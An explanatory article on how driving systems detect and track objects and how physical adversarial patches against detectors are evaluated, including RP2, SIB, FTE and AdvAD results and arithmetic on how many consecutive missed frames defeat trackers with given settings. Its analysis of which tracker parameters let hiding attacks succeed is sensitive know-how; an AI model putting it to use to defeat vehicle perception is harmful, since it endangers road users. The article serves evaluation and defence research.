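# Single-Frame Detection, Tracking over Time, and What Static-Image Attack Results Say about Autonomous Vehicles

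## How a driving system turns camera frames into tracked objects

An autonomous vehicle senses the road with cameras and, in many designs, with radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). Software turns those readings into steering, throttle and braking, usually through a chain of modules. Perception finds nearby objects, and localization works out where the vehicle is. Prediction estimates where other road users will go next. Planning then chooses a path and a speed, and control carries them out. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, treats this chain as the standard architecture and sets aside newer systems that replace it with one end-to-end network.

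Security researchers have focused much of their effort on the object detector, a model that finds and labels objects, usually in one image at a time. A printed pattern can cause it to make errors. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) reviewed the published attacks that make detectors miss road objects and found that all of them were judged only by their effect on the detector. Software between the detector and the brakes compares each frame with earlier ones, so the vehicle does not brake based on a single image. The effect of a detection error depends heavily on how that software handles it.

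### One car, one frame

When a vehicle follows a grey hatchback down a city street, its camera might record 30 frames a second. For each frame, the detector returns a list of boxes. The hatchback gets a box around its outline, the label "car" and a confidence score, for example 0.93. The detector processes each frame separately, so its output doesn't indicate that the hatchback in frame 101 is the same car as the one in frame 100.

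The raw output also contains many doubtful boxes, so the system keeps only boxes with confidence above a threshold. In *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking*, Bewley, Ge and colleagues (2016) passed only detections with a probability above 50% to their tracker, SORT. Adžemović (2025) explains in *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* that a higher threshold lets through fewer false detections but discards more real objects, and that SORT's performance is highly sensitive to the threshold.

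### From boxes to a track

The tracker links these boxes over time. It creates, updates and deletes tracks, each of which is a running record of one object's position, motion and identity across frames. Running a detector on each frame separately and then linking the results is called tracking by detection. Adžemović's survey still ranks it as the dominant approach, and SORT is about the simplest version of it.

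At each new frame, SORT first predicts where each tracked object's box will be. The hatchback's track holds the centre, area and proportions of its box, and the rates at which the centre and area are changing. SORT assumes that these rates stay constant between frames, so if the centre was at horizontal pixel 600 and moving right by 2 pixels a frame, SORT predicts that it will be at 602.

The tracker then decides which new box belongs to which track, a step called association. SORT scores the overlap between two boxes by intersection over union, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover together. Identical boxes score 1, and boxes that don't overlap score 0. If the hatchback's predicted box is 100 pixels wide and the new detection is the same size but 10 pixels to one side, the score is 90/110, or about 0.82. At 50 pixels to the side, the score drops to a third. With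 several cars in view, a standard method called the Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total overlap, and the tracker rejects any pair that scores below a set minimum.

Suppose the detector's box for the hatchback is centred on pixel 606. The tracker now has two figures for the same position, 602 and 606, and neither deserves full trust, since cars change speed and detectors place their boxes a little unevenly. The Kalman filter, a method from around 1960 for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements, combines them:

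new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

The Kalman gain, K, lies between 0 and 1 in this simple case. The filter computes it from the uncertainty of the prediction relative to that of the measurement. The track follows the detector closely when K is near 1 and stays near its predicted course when K is near 0. With K at 0.5, the new estimate is 604. The 4-pixel discrepancy also corrects the velocity through a separate gain. If that gain is 0.1, the velocity rises from 2 to 2.4 pixels a frame. These numbers are only illustrative, but in general a box in the wrong place changes both the system's estimate of where the car is now and its prediction of where the car will be next.

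If no detection matches the track, the filter uses its uncorrected prediction as the estimate. The estimate's uncertainty grows with each frame without a match, so the filter gives more weight to the next matching detection.

### When tracks begin and end

Some boxes match no existing track. One may be a van pulling out of a side street, or a reflection in a shop window that the detector mistook for a van. To filter out false detections, trackers create a track only after the detector has found the object in H consecutive frames, where H is the hit count. In SORT, one miss during this probation period discards the candidate. SORT starts each new track with a velocity of zero and marks that velocity as very uncertain because it has not yet been measured.

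The opposite case is a track that no box matches. The tracker continues the track using predictions, and deletes it after R consecutive frames without a matching detection. R is called the reserved age. Both names come from *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019), which cites a recommendation to tie both numbers to the camera's frame rate, with H at 0.2 seconds' worth of frames and R at 2 seconds' worth. Wang and colleagues list the settings of two driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and the open-source Autoware.AI, and of a research tracker.

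| Tracker settings | H (frames) | R (frames) | Given by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORT, default | 3 | 1 | Adžemović |
| Autoware.AI | 3 | 5 | Wang and colleagues |
| Baidu Apollo | 4 | 6 | Wang and colleagues |
| Research tracker | 4 | 40 | Wang and colleagues |
| Recommendation at 30 frames a second | 6 | 60 | Jia and colleagues |

The values of R vary more than the values of H. Bewley and colleagues deleted a track almost at once because their constant-velocity assumption predicts real motion poorly, so a track without fresh detections soon drifts away from its object. Early deletion also saves computation, and they accepted that an object that reappeared would get a new identity. A designer who cares more about not losing a pedestrian behind a parked van will accept some drift and set R high, although the system will then also keep the tracks of objects that really have gone for longer.

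Autoware's *multi_object_tracker*, a component of the open-source driving software, measures a track's lifetime in seconds rather than frames, with a documented default of 1.0 second. It works in map coordinates, in metres, while SORT works in image pixels. Before accepting a match, it checks the distance between the object and the track, and the object's area as seen from above, against limits that depend on the type of object. It uses different motion models for pedestrians, bicycles, cars and large vehicles, and it accepts detections from lidar, from radar, and from detectors that combine camera and lidar.

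### What the tracker is for

Detectors can miss an object in some frames even when nobody is attacking them. Wang and colleagues filmed an ordinary stop sign with a phone at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and ran the video through several detectors. YOLO v5, a fast design that finds and labels objects in one pass, detected the sign in every frame under 20 metres. It detected the sign in 89.4% of frames between 25 and 30 metres, 52.3% between 30 and 35, 25.3% between 35 and 40, and none beyond that. Faster R-CNN, a two-stage design that is generally slower, detected the sign in every frame at every distance. YOLO v5's percentages don't show how its misses were spread, and some may have come in one unbroken run at the far end of a range. Even so, a car that used YOLO v5 and acted on each frame separately would detect the sign, lose it and detect it again as it approached.

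Objects also pass behind one another. If a bus crosses between the camera and the hatchback, the detector reports the bus but not the hatchback. Bewley and colleagues noticed that matching by overlap handles short occlusions like this, because the bus's box differs too much in size from the hatchback's predicted box to take over its track. The hatchback's track gets no update and follows its predicted motion. Whether the track lasts until the bus has passed depends on R.

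Tracking matters most for driving because it lets the system estimate speed. A photograph of a hatchback 15 metres ahead looks much the same whether the car is pulling away or standing still, but the planner needs the car's speed. The system estimates velocity by comparing an object's positions at different times, which requires matching those positions to the same object. Autoware's documentation gives the tracker's main purpose as assigning identities and estimating velocity. A design document from TIER IV, a Japanese company that develops Autoware, adds that tracking can yield acceleration and a better estimate of which way an object is facing.

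The prediction module then extends the hatchback's track a few seconds into the future, and the planner picks a speed that keeps a safe gap. The controller turns that speed into throttle and brake. In the driving system that Wang and colleagues assembled for their tests, a Kalman-filter tracker fed a lane-following planner taken from Apollo, and two classic controllers, one for speed and one for steering, carried out the plan. None of the modules after the tracker received the detector's boxes directly. If the detector loses the hatchback for three frames but the track survives, the planner's input still includes the car.

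### Other ways of using time

A tracker works on the detector's finished output, whereas temporal fusion happens inside the detector, which combines data or internal features from several moments before it reports any box. A vehicle can use both, with a temporal-fusion detector feeding an ordinary tracker. Some research models, including MOTR and TrackFormer in Adžemović's survey, learn detection and association together and so have no separate tracker with hand-set rules.

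A driving system needs to remember signs for longer than a short frame limit allows. Suppose a car queues for a minute in front of a stop sign, with a lorry blocking the camera's view of it. A tracker with R at 60 frames drops the sign two seconds after the last detection, though the car is still required to stop. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which reports measurements on commercial sign-recognition systems, describes a common design called spatial memory. Once the system has detected a sign, it keeps the sign until the car has passed it, regardless of how many frames that takes. A stored map that includes the sign's position can serve a similar purpose without any detection.

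### The vocabulary of attacks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines an adversarial example as an input that an attacker can alter, often only minimally, so that a model assigns it any class the attacker chooses. Such attacks change the model's input while it is in use, without changing the model or its training data. The definition suits a classifier, which gives one label to a whole image, but a detector can go wrong in more ways. In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) note that an attack on a detector has to influence whether the model reports an object at all, as well as what label the object gets.

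An adversarial patch confines the alteration to one area that an attacker can print. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea for classifiers, with a printed image meant to work in any scene and anywhere in the camera's view. Patches used against detectors usually target a particular object. *AdvScene* (2026) describes patches as localized perturbations that cause a model to fail when placed on or near a target object. The printed pattern stays the same, but as a car approaches, the patch grows in the image, the viewing angle changes, and the light may change too.

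A hiding attack makes the detector miss a real object. It only has to push the object's confidence score below the threshold, not remove every trace of the object from the model's output. An appearing attack makes the detector report an object that is not there, and a shifting attack makes it report a real object in the wrong place. Jia and colleagues designed a shifting attack to exploit the tracker. If the displaced box still overlaps the tracker's prediction, it will match the existing track, and the Kalman filter will then treat the displacement as motion.

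Detectors also miss objects, report phantoms and misplace boxes in normal operation, and the tracker is designed to handle these errors. R carries tracks through misses, H screens out phantoms, and the Kalman filter smooths misplaced boxes. These defences suit intermittent errors. The Kalman filter, for example, assumes that measurement errors average out to zero, and a patch that pushes the box to the left in every frame violates that assumption.

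Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's internals, such as its structure and parameters. A black-box attacker has no such access and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. NIST calls the cases in between gray-box, as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. One black-box method is model transfer, in which the attacker designs a pattern to fool a model they can inspect and relies on it to fool the target model too.

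NIST's definition of white-box access covers the whole machine-learning system, whereas Zhao and colleagues use the term for access to the detector's structure and parameters. An attacker with a complete copy of a vehicle's detector meets the second definition but may not meet NIST's, because, as Wang and colleagues note, the attacker may not know the tracking parameters of the car that will drive past.

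## What a static-image attack test measures

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, stuck two printed stickers on a real stop sign, filmed it outdoors and ran the video through YOLO v2, an older relative of YOLO v5. The detector missed the sign in 63.5% of the frames. Most attack papers report a per-frame success rate like this as their main result. It is the share of tested frames in which the attack has its intended effect on the detector. Its implications for a car depend on which frames the researchers tested and how.

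### Inside a success rate

The 63.5% is 146 frames out of 230. Recording began 30 feet (9 metres) from the sign and ended when the sign had left the picture. A car at 30 mph covers that distance in 0.7 seconds, enough time for a camera running at 30 frames a second to record about 20 frames. At the same frame rate, 230 frames last nearly eight seconds, so the camera probably approached at about walking pace. The misses weren't evenly spread, and the detector found the stickered sign very often when part of it had left the picture.

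The result also depends on the confidence threshold. Eykholt and colleagues set YOLO v2 to keep any box that scored above 0.1, instead of the default 0.25, which made the sign harder to hide. They then tested Faster R-CNN at its default of 0.8. Scores from different models don't share a common scale, so the two columns below aren't strictly comparable. The poster in the table is a full-size print that covers the whole sign.

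| Test | Missed by YOLO v2 | Missed by Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, indoors | 85.6% | 85.9% |
| Stickers, indoors | 85.0% | 58.9% |
| Poster, outdoors | 72.5% | 40.2% |
| Stickers, outdoors | 63.5% | 18.9% |

Someone quoting a single success rate for this attack could therefore pick anything from 19% to 86%. The paper gives no matching figures for an unaltered sign.

Tested distances differ widely between studies. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) describes 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle, with the strongest effect at 1 to 1.5 metres, much closer than a moving car should get to a pedestrian. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a test vehicle drove towards a printed stop sign from 50 metres away, and the adversarial pattern fooled its detector at 25 and 20 metres.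 Those distances are more relevant to driving, but results at two distances don't show how the detector performs over the whole approach.

### The dispute over moving cameras

The first printed attacks worked in photographs taken from close up. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) objected in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a car's camera sees a sign from many distances and angles. They altered 100 cropped photographs of stop signs to fool a YOLO detector, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints. At half a metre, the detector found 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered with the most effective of three methods. At 1.5 metres the rates were 28% and 27%, so the alterations made little difference. The team attributed this to the alterations' fine detail becoming too small for the camera to resolve.

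They also drove a car towards larger prints while the detector processed two frames a second. The detector rarely misread the altered signs, and in the one clear failure it labelled a sign as a sports ball in two frames. They argued that a simple majority vote over recent frames would be enough to recover the correct label.

Their own results gave reason not to generalize. A coarser pattern, made to fool a traffic-sign classifier, worked better at 1.5 metres than at half a metre. They also conceded that their attack on the detector was not ideal, because much of it targeted outputs unrelated to stop signs.

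The same summer, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) introduced the Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2) method in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. Their stickers caused a classifier to classify a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a car moving at up to 20 mph. They tested every tenth frame and cropped each one to the sign before classifying it.

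The argument then centred on that crop. In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues replied with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran the RP2 videos through YOLO and Faster R-CNN, and both detectors found the altered signs about as well as unaltered ones. They argued that cropping to the sign and resizing it to 32 by 32 pixels removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to draw its own box around the sign and never places it perfectly, so the pattern is shifted and rescaled by the time the detector labels it. The detector also uses the sign's surroundings, which the crop discards.

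They claimed only that nobody had yet shown a pattern that could fool a detector, not that detectors were immune. By December three of the four had made such patterns. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) reports fooling both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, including with physical objects, though this took large changes to the image. The 2018 sticker and poster tests showed that an adapted RP2 could also fool detectors.

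After that, researchers argued mostly about range. Zhao and colleagues noted that an earlier detector attack had worked only up to 12 metres away and 15 degrees to the side, while a car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake on a dry road. Their own attack, which later papers call SIB after the title *Seeing isn't Believing*, worked from 1 to 25 metres away and up to 60 degrees to either side. Its headline success rate of 92.4% is a maximum. Across outdoor settings, the paper reports rates of over 60% against YOLO v3 and 78% against Faster R-CNN.

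Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), a different team from the Jia and Lu who attacked trackers, extended the attack distance to 30 metres in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*. They tested their method, FTE, against YOLO v5 and filmed more than 1,000 clips in sun, under cloud and at night. They also fooled the sign recognition of one 2021 car. In their earlier paper, Lu and colleagues were right that patterns made for a single view fail when the camera moves, but their doubt that anyone could make a pattern for many views turned out to be wrong.

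### Training a pattern over many views

RP2, SIB and FTE all build the camera's movement into the design of the pattern. The underlying idea, Expectation over Transformation, came from earlier work on classifiers. A computer generates many versions of the object with the pattern on it, at different sizes, angles, positions and brightnesses. It then adjusts the pattern to reduce the detector's average score for the object over all of them:

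choose δ to minimize the average of J(t(x + δ)) over many views t

Here x is the object, δ is the pattern, t is a randomly chosen change of view, and J is the detector's score for the object. The process favours details that work across the whole range of distances, because a detail that works at only one distance barely lowers the average score.

The pattern can only be as general as the views used to make it. Eykholt and colleagues found that their first detector patterns failed when the sign moved to another part of the image. YOLO v2 divides the image into a 19 by 19 grid, and different cells handle the sign when it moves, so they added random positions and rotations. RP2's first version had already mixed real photographs with simulated changes, because simulation can miss physical effects. SIB added realistic backgrounds and interfered with the features a network extracts before reaching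 a decision. FTE added blur to imitate camera shake and reduced resolution to imitate distance.

Eykholt and colleagues found that in poor light, at long distances and at sharp angles, the camera failed to record the attack pattern's detail, while the sign's shape, colour and lettering stayed visible. The detector then found the sign.

### Four kinds of transfer

Researchers say that an attack "transfers" when it keeps working under new conditions, but they use the word for at least four different changes.

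The most basic change is from screen to print. Printers can't reproduce every colour, and the camera adds its own errors. RP2 penalizes colours that a printer can't match. Photographing the print from one position is enough to test this step, and the earliest physical demonstrations did roughly that.

Generalizing from one view to a vehicle's whole approach to a sign is harder. Wang and colleagues noted that earlier teams moved the camera straight at the sign and turned the sign to imitate an angle, whereas real signs stand beside the road. When they rebuilt the RP2 sticker attack and tested it in the original outdoor set-up, it hid the sign in 61.0% of frames, close to the 63.5% originally reported. In their roadside videos, it hid the sign in 41.8% of frames between 4 and 5 metres, and in only 10.0% between 5 and 10 metres. The distances in the two set-ups largely overlap, so the viewing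 geometry may account for much of the gap, although other details may also differ.

FTE shows how much the choice of distances can matter. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* reports a rate of 98.7% for a reproduction at the original paper's distances, compared with the original's 98.8%. Wang and colleagues averaged their own reproduction over 4 to 45 metres and got 41.0%.

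In outdoor tests, Eykholt and colleagues' stickers had a success rate of 63.5% on the model they were made for and 18.9% on Faster R-CNN. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* lists the 18.9% as RP2's original transfer rate, alongside 46.1% for SIB and 89.8% for FTE. For SIB, Zhao and colleagues themselves highlight rates of "up to" 90% indoors and 72% outdoors, so it matters whether a quoted transfer rate is an average or the best case.

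A recent attack, AdvAD, trains one patch against two detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, which is meant to help it work on other detectors too. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) first tested the patch by pasting it digitally onto objects in standard photo collections. They measured mean average precision (mAP), which rewards a detector for finding objects and penalizes it for false or badly placed boxes, averaged over all object types. Because any patch covers part of the object, they also tested plain patches for comparison. On the MS-COCO collection, replacing a grey patch with the AdvAD patch cut YOLOv5's mAP from 58.9% to 23.6% and Faster R-CNN's from 47.0% to 29.3%. The mAP of SSD, a detector not used to train the patch, fell from 56.9% to 32.1%.

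Of the three results, only the SSD one is evidence of model transfer. When Zhu and colleagues trained a patch on both YOLOv5 and SSD instead, SSD's mAP fell to 21.0%, 11 points lower than when SSD was left out of the training. They also put the patch on trucks in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and printed it for indoor and outdoor scenes. They show example images of detector errors from both the simulated and printed tests but report no success rates. The simulator only supplied images for the detector, and no simulated car drove using the detector's output. AdvAD therefore gives solid figures for digital attacks, but its simulated and physical tests show only that the patch can work.

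The last change is from testing a detector to testing a vehicle. Eykholt and colleagues said that they had attacked a detector in isolation, and that a real system would generally act on a majority of its predictions rather than on a few frames. The evidence so far suggests a large gap between detector results and vehicle behavior. RP2, SIB and FTE caused no missed stops in Wang and colleagues' simulated driving system, and most attempts to transfer them to production cars failed.

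### When the detector misses the clean sign too

A missed detection counts as an effect of the attack only if the detector would have found the object without it. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) describes tests with cut-out figures of people, in which detection fell with distance even when the figures carried no patch. If researchers count every miss as a success for the attack, they include failures that the attack did not cause.

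The remedy is to film the clean object under the same conditions and compare:

corrected success = (clean detection rate − attacked detection rate) / clean detection rate

If the detector finds the clean sign in 80% of frames and the altered one in 20%, the attack's raw success rate is 80%, but the corrected rate is (80 − 20)/80, or 75%. The corrected rate estimates the share of otherwise detectable signs that the pattern hid. It is undefined when the detector never finds the clean sign.

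In Lu and colleagues' A4 test at 1.5 metres, the detector found 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones. The 73% miss rate on altered signs therefore overstates the attack's effect, which was to reduce detection by (28 − 27)/28, or about 4%.

Wang and colleagues published clean and attacked rates side by side, so the correction is easy to apply to their results. These are their detection rates for YOLO v2 and the RP2 sign, with the corrected values worked out from them:

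| Distance | Clean sign found | RP2 sign found | Raw success | Corrected success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% | 41.8% | 41.8% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% | 23.8% | −6.9% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% | 65.4% | −10.5% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% | 99.9% | none |
| 25–45 m | 0% | 0% | 100% | none |

The paper gives an overall success rate of 71.2%, the unweighted average over nine distance ranges (the last row of the table combines four of them). In five of the nine, YOLO v2 never detected the clean sign. A car at constant speed records the same number of frames in every metre, so a fairer average weights each range by its length. With this weighting, the corrected success rate is just under 5% over the 16 metres in which the clean sign was ever detected.

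The negative values mean the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one. Each rate is based on at least 400 video frames, but neighbouring frames are so alike that they carry much less information than 400 independent photographs, so differences of a few points are probably noise.

The first version of RP2 used a stricter form of the correction. It paired each attacked image with a clean one from the same distance and angle, and counted only the pairs in which the classifier read the clean sign correctly. The later detector tests dropped this baseline. Dropping it may not have mattered much at 9 metres or less, where YOLO v2 found every clean sign in Wang and colleagues' videos, but it matters a great deal for averages that include distances up to 45 metres.

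Some attacks still succeed after the correction. For FTE against YOLO v5, the same weighting lowers the overall rate from 41.0% to about 22%. But between 30 and 35 metres, the detector found the clean sign in 52.3% of frames and the altered one in 3.9%, a corrected success rate of 93%. The pattern does hide the sign at that distance, though it has almost no effect closer than 20 metres.

### Why most frames show a small sign

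Frames that are evenly spread over distance are very unevenly spread over image size. In a simple camera model, an object of width L at distance D appears in the image with a width of

s = L × f / D

where f is the camera's focal length, measured in pixels. With a sign 0.75 metres wide and a focal length of 2,000 pixels, the sign is 25 pixels wide at 60 metres, 50 pixels at 30 metres and 100 pixels at 15 metres. Each halving of the distance doubles the size.

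If the car drives at 30 mph (13.4 metres a second) and the camera takes 20 frames a second, the car moves 0.67 metres between frames. The camera records about 45 frames while the sign grows from 25 to 50 pixels, but only about 22 while it grows from 50 to 100. That is 1.8 frames for each pixel of growth in the first stretch and 0.45 in the second, so frames per pixel fall to a quarter when the sign's size doubles.

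Wang and colleagues derive the general rule. If the car starts at distance D₀ and drives at speed v with η frames a second, the number of frames recorded by the time the sign reaches size s is

F = (D₀ − L × f / s) × η / v

The rate at which F grows with s gives the number of frames per unit of size:

dF/ds = η × L × f / (v × s²)

The number of frames in which an object appears at a given size is inversely proportional to the square of that size. The car's speed and the camera's frame rate change the total number of frames but not the shape of the distribution. Wang and colleagues counted the frames at each size in 30 simulated approaches at 25 mph and found a similar distribution.

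Earlier attack designers often sampled sign sizes evenly from a chosen range, as though a car recorded large signs as often as small ones. If the same approach continues down to 7.5 metres, where the sign is 200 pixels wide, sizes from 25 to 50 pixels make up 14% of the size range but 57% of the frames. For sizes from 100 to 200 pixels, the shares are reversed. An average over evenly spaced sizes can therefore differ sharply from an average over the frames a car records, even with the same pattern and detector.

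The size formula also gives the road distance that matches a test on a small print. In *The Outline of Deception* (2025), a study of attacks on traffic-sign classifiers, the signs were A4 prints and the sample photographs were taken from half a metre away. The attacks succeeded less often as the distance grew. An A4 sheet is 21 centimetres wide, so at half a metre it looks as wide as a 0.75-metre sign at 1.8 metres. A car at 30 mph covers that distance in less than three frames.

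## How many frames an attack must win against a tracker

A tracker ignores most single-frame errors. To remove an object that already has a track, a hiding attack has to make the detector miss it in R consecutive frames, because a single matching detection resets the count of misses. To add an object that isn't there, an appearing attack has to make the detector report it in H consecutive frames. An average per-frame success rate doesn't show whether an attack succeeds in enough consecutive frames to do either.

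### The 98% claim

Jia and colleagues concluded that an attack aimed only at the detector needs a success rate of over 98% when R = 60, the recommended setting for a camera at 30 frames a second. No published attack had come close to that rate. The figure comes from 59/60, or 98.3%, because an attack that succeeds in 59 of 60 frames and fails in one still leaves the track in place.

The 60 missed frames must be consecutive, so an attack's average success rate over a whole test doesn't by itself determine whether the tracker deletes the track. A pattern that hides a sign in 98% of frames won't always hide it for 60 in a row, while one that hides it in only half of 120 frames will make the tracker delete the track if those 60 misses are consecutive.

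Their experiment also shows that a track can lose its object before reaching the limit of R consecutive misses. They reproduced an earlier patch attack that erases a vehicle from the detector's output and tested it on 20 driving clips, with R set to 60 and to 5. Only R consecutive misses guaranteed success, but shorter runs still worked up to about 25% of the time. If the camera car changed heading while the detector was missing the vehicle, the vehicle could reappear too far from its predicted position to match its old track.

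### The arithmetic of runs

Suppose an attack succeeds in each frame with probability p, independently of the other frames. The chance that it succeeds in all R frames of a given window is then p^R. For p = 0.98 and R = 60, that is about 30%.

A car records many overlapping windows, so the average wait for a run of R successes is more informative. Call it W(R). The attack first needs a run of R − 1, which takes W(R − 1) frames on average, and then one more frame. With probability 1 − p that frame is a failure and the attack starts again from nothing:

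W(R) = W(R − 1) + 1 + (1 − p) × W(R)

Starting from W(0) = 0, this works out to

W(R) = (1 − p^R) / ((1 − p) × p^R)

The table shows the formula's results for the R settings that Wang and colleagues list for Autoware.AI (5), Apollo (6) and a research tracker (40), and for the recommended setting of 60.

| R | Average wait at p = 0.7 | At p = 0.9 | At p = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17 frames | 7 frames | 5 frames |
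| 6 | 25 frames | 9 frames | 6 frames |
| 40 | 5.2 million frames | 670 frames | 62 frames |
| 60 | 6.6 billion frames | 5,600 frames | 118 frames |

A car approaching a sign at 30 mph records about 92 frames between 45 and 4 metres away, at 30 frames a second. If the tracker deletes a track after R consecutive missed frames, an attack that succeeds in 70% of frames has a good chance of deleting the track in that time when R is 6, and almost none when R is 40. With R = 60, an attack that succeeds in 90% of frames would need about three minutes of continuous viewing on average.

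The 98% claim therefore depends almost entirely on the choice of R. So does a rule of thumb in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, which grades attacks by how continuous their errors are. An attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames can score at most medium, and the survey lists patches that hide objects as needing a high score. But at exactly 90%, the average wait is 9 frames for one tracker in the table and 5,600 for another.

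### Deleting a track or preventing one

A hiding attack can also stop a track from ever forming, which is much easier because it only has to prevent H consecutive detections.

With a 70% attack, the detector still finds the object in 30% of frames. If H is 4, the formula gives an average wait of about 175 frames, or nearly six seconds at 30 frames a second, for four detections in a row. With Apollo's settings, as Wang and colleagues list them, a 70% attack would delete an existing track after about 25 frames, and the tracker would then take about 175 frames to start a new one. If these conditions lasted, the object would be missing from the tracker's output almost 90% of the time.

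The difference is larger with the recommended settings, H = 6 and R = 60. An attack that succeeds on 70% of frames would keep a new track from forming for 65 seconds on average, but would need nearly seven years to delete an existing one. Jia and colleagues' figure covers only deletion.

Whether an attack has to delete a track therefore depends on where the pattern starts to work. If the camera can't resolve the pattern at long range, the detector finds the sign normally and the tracker creates a track before the attack takes effect. If the pattern works from the first frame in which the detector could otherwise have found the sign, R doesn't matter.

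The same calculation applies to appearing attacks, with the roles of detections and misses swapped. When H is 4, a pattern that produces a phantom in 30% of frames needs about 175 frames to get a track, while one that produces it in 70% needs about 11.

### Settings in papers and in driving software

The recommended settings come from a 2018 tracking paper, *Online Multi-Object Tracking with Dual Matching Attention Networks*, not from a driving system, and Jia and colleagues note that real deployments use smaller values. Frame counts are hard to interpret without the frame rate. At 30 frames a second, Apollo's six frames last 0.2 seconds and Autoware.AI's five last 0.17, about a tenth of the recommended 2 seconds. At 10 frames a second, they last 0.6 and 0.5 seconds.

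Both systems have changed since then. According to earlier documentation for Autoware, the successor to Autoware.AI, the tracker needed three measurements before it treated a track as confident. The current documentation no longer lists this setting but still gives a track lifetime of 1.0 second. For a camera working alone at 30 frames a second, that lifetime corresponds to R = 30, and an attack that succeeds on 90% of frames would take about 226 frames on average to succeed on 30 in a row.

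Autoware's code also keeps a running probability that each tracked object exists, and lowers it while no measurement arrives. According to a code review by CodeScene (2026), a TIER IV developer raised the half-life of that probability from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds in August 2025. The purpose stated in the change's title was to reduce lost tracks. After one second without measurements, the probability now falls to a quarter of its starting value instead of a tenth.

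*Apollo 感知模块核心算法详解*, an unofficial Chinese guide to Apollo's perception code, gives 0.3 seconds as the limit on how long a lidar track can go without a match. Its description of the camera tracker leaves out H and R, so it neither confirms nor replaces the values of 4 and 6. After the tracks from the separate sensors are fused, another module decides which objects to publish, using a default threshold of 0.7 for the probability that an object exists.

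A tracker that uses a probability or score doesn't follow the consecutive-frame rule exactly. Blickfeld, a lidar maker, documents a tracker that raises a track's existence probability at each match, lowers it gradually when matches stop, and deletes the track below a minimum. Suppose, for illustration, that a score starts at its maximum of 1, gains 0.1 with each match and loses 0.05 with each miss. Twenty straight misses bring it to zero and delete the track, as they would under the consecutive-frame rule with R = 20. But an attack that causes a miss in 90% of frames lowers the score by 0.035 a frame on average and deletes the track after roughly 30 frames. Under the consecutive-frame rule, the same attack would need 72 frames because one detection cancels all the earlier misses.

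Rules for creating tracks vary too. MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB, offers a tracker that stores a short history of matches for each track and treats new tracks as tentative until it confirms them. If such a tracker required three matches in five updates, an object detected in 30% of frames would have a 16% chance of passing in any given five updates. If the rule required four detections in four frames, the chance would be 0.8%. A hiding attack that only makes detections flicker would do much worse against the three-in-five rule, but an attack that makes a false object appear would do better.

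Attackers may not need a tracker's exact settings. *SlowPerception* (2024), a study of attacks that slow perception down, found that mainstream trackers use similar values. These trackers generally add a candidate to their internal pool after no more than two frames, but leave it out of their results until it reaches H.

### Misses come in clusters

All these calculations treat frames as independent. Neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene, so a detector that misses a sign in one frame will probably miss it in the next. The attack's success rate also changes with distance and angle, which can help or hurt the attacker.

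Clustered misses hurt the attack in Wang and colleagues' roadside videos of the FTE sign. YOLO v5 missed the sign in 41.0% of frames on average. If those misses were independent, a run of six would take about 355 frames, nearly four times as many as a 30 mph approach provides. The misses were instead concentrated beyond 30 metres, where the detector missed the sign in at least 96% of frames, producing more than 30 frames of almost unbroken misses. That is enough to delete a track under Apollo's settings, but there would rarely be a track to delete at that range, because the detector often missed the clean sign as well. Between 20 and 5 metres, the detector found the altered sign in practically every frame. At 30 mph, the car travels less than 2 metres during four detections, so the tracker would be tracking the sign by about 18 metres at the latest.

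Wang and colleagues tested a patterned T-shirt that hides its wearer from YOLO v2, adding the pattern digitally to real footage. The detector missed the pedestrian in at least 86% of frames at every distance beyond 15 metres, and in at most 31% at closer distances. These rates include misses that would have happened without the pattern. They estimate that a car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to brake, so the detector starts finding the pedestrian in most frames only when it is nearly too late to stop. Misses near the end of an approach would have much less effect.

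Wang and colleagues' simulation accounts for how an attack's success rate changes with distance, but not for the similarity of neighbouring frames. It divides the approach into nine ranges and drops each detection at random, with a probability equal to the success rate measured for that range. If successes cluster in neighbouring frames instead, existing tracks become easier to delete and new ones harder to prevent. For example, if an attack succeeds in 70% of frames and neighbouring frames always share the same outcome, the chance of missing six in a row is 70%, compared with 12% if frames are independent. The chance of detecting four in a row also rises, from 0.8% to 30%.

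The most direct remedy is to report the longest unbroken run of misses in each test, because readers can compare that figure with R.

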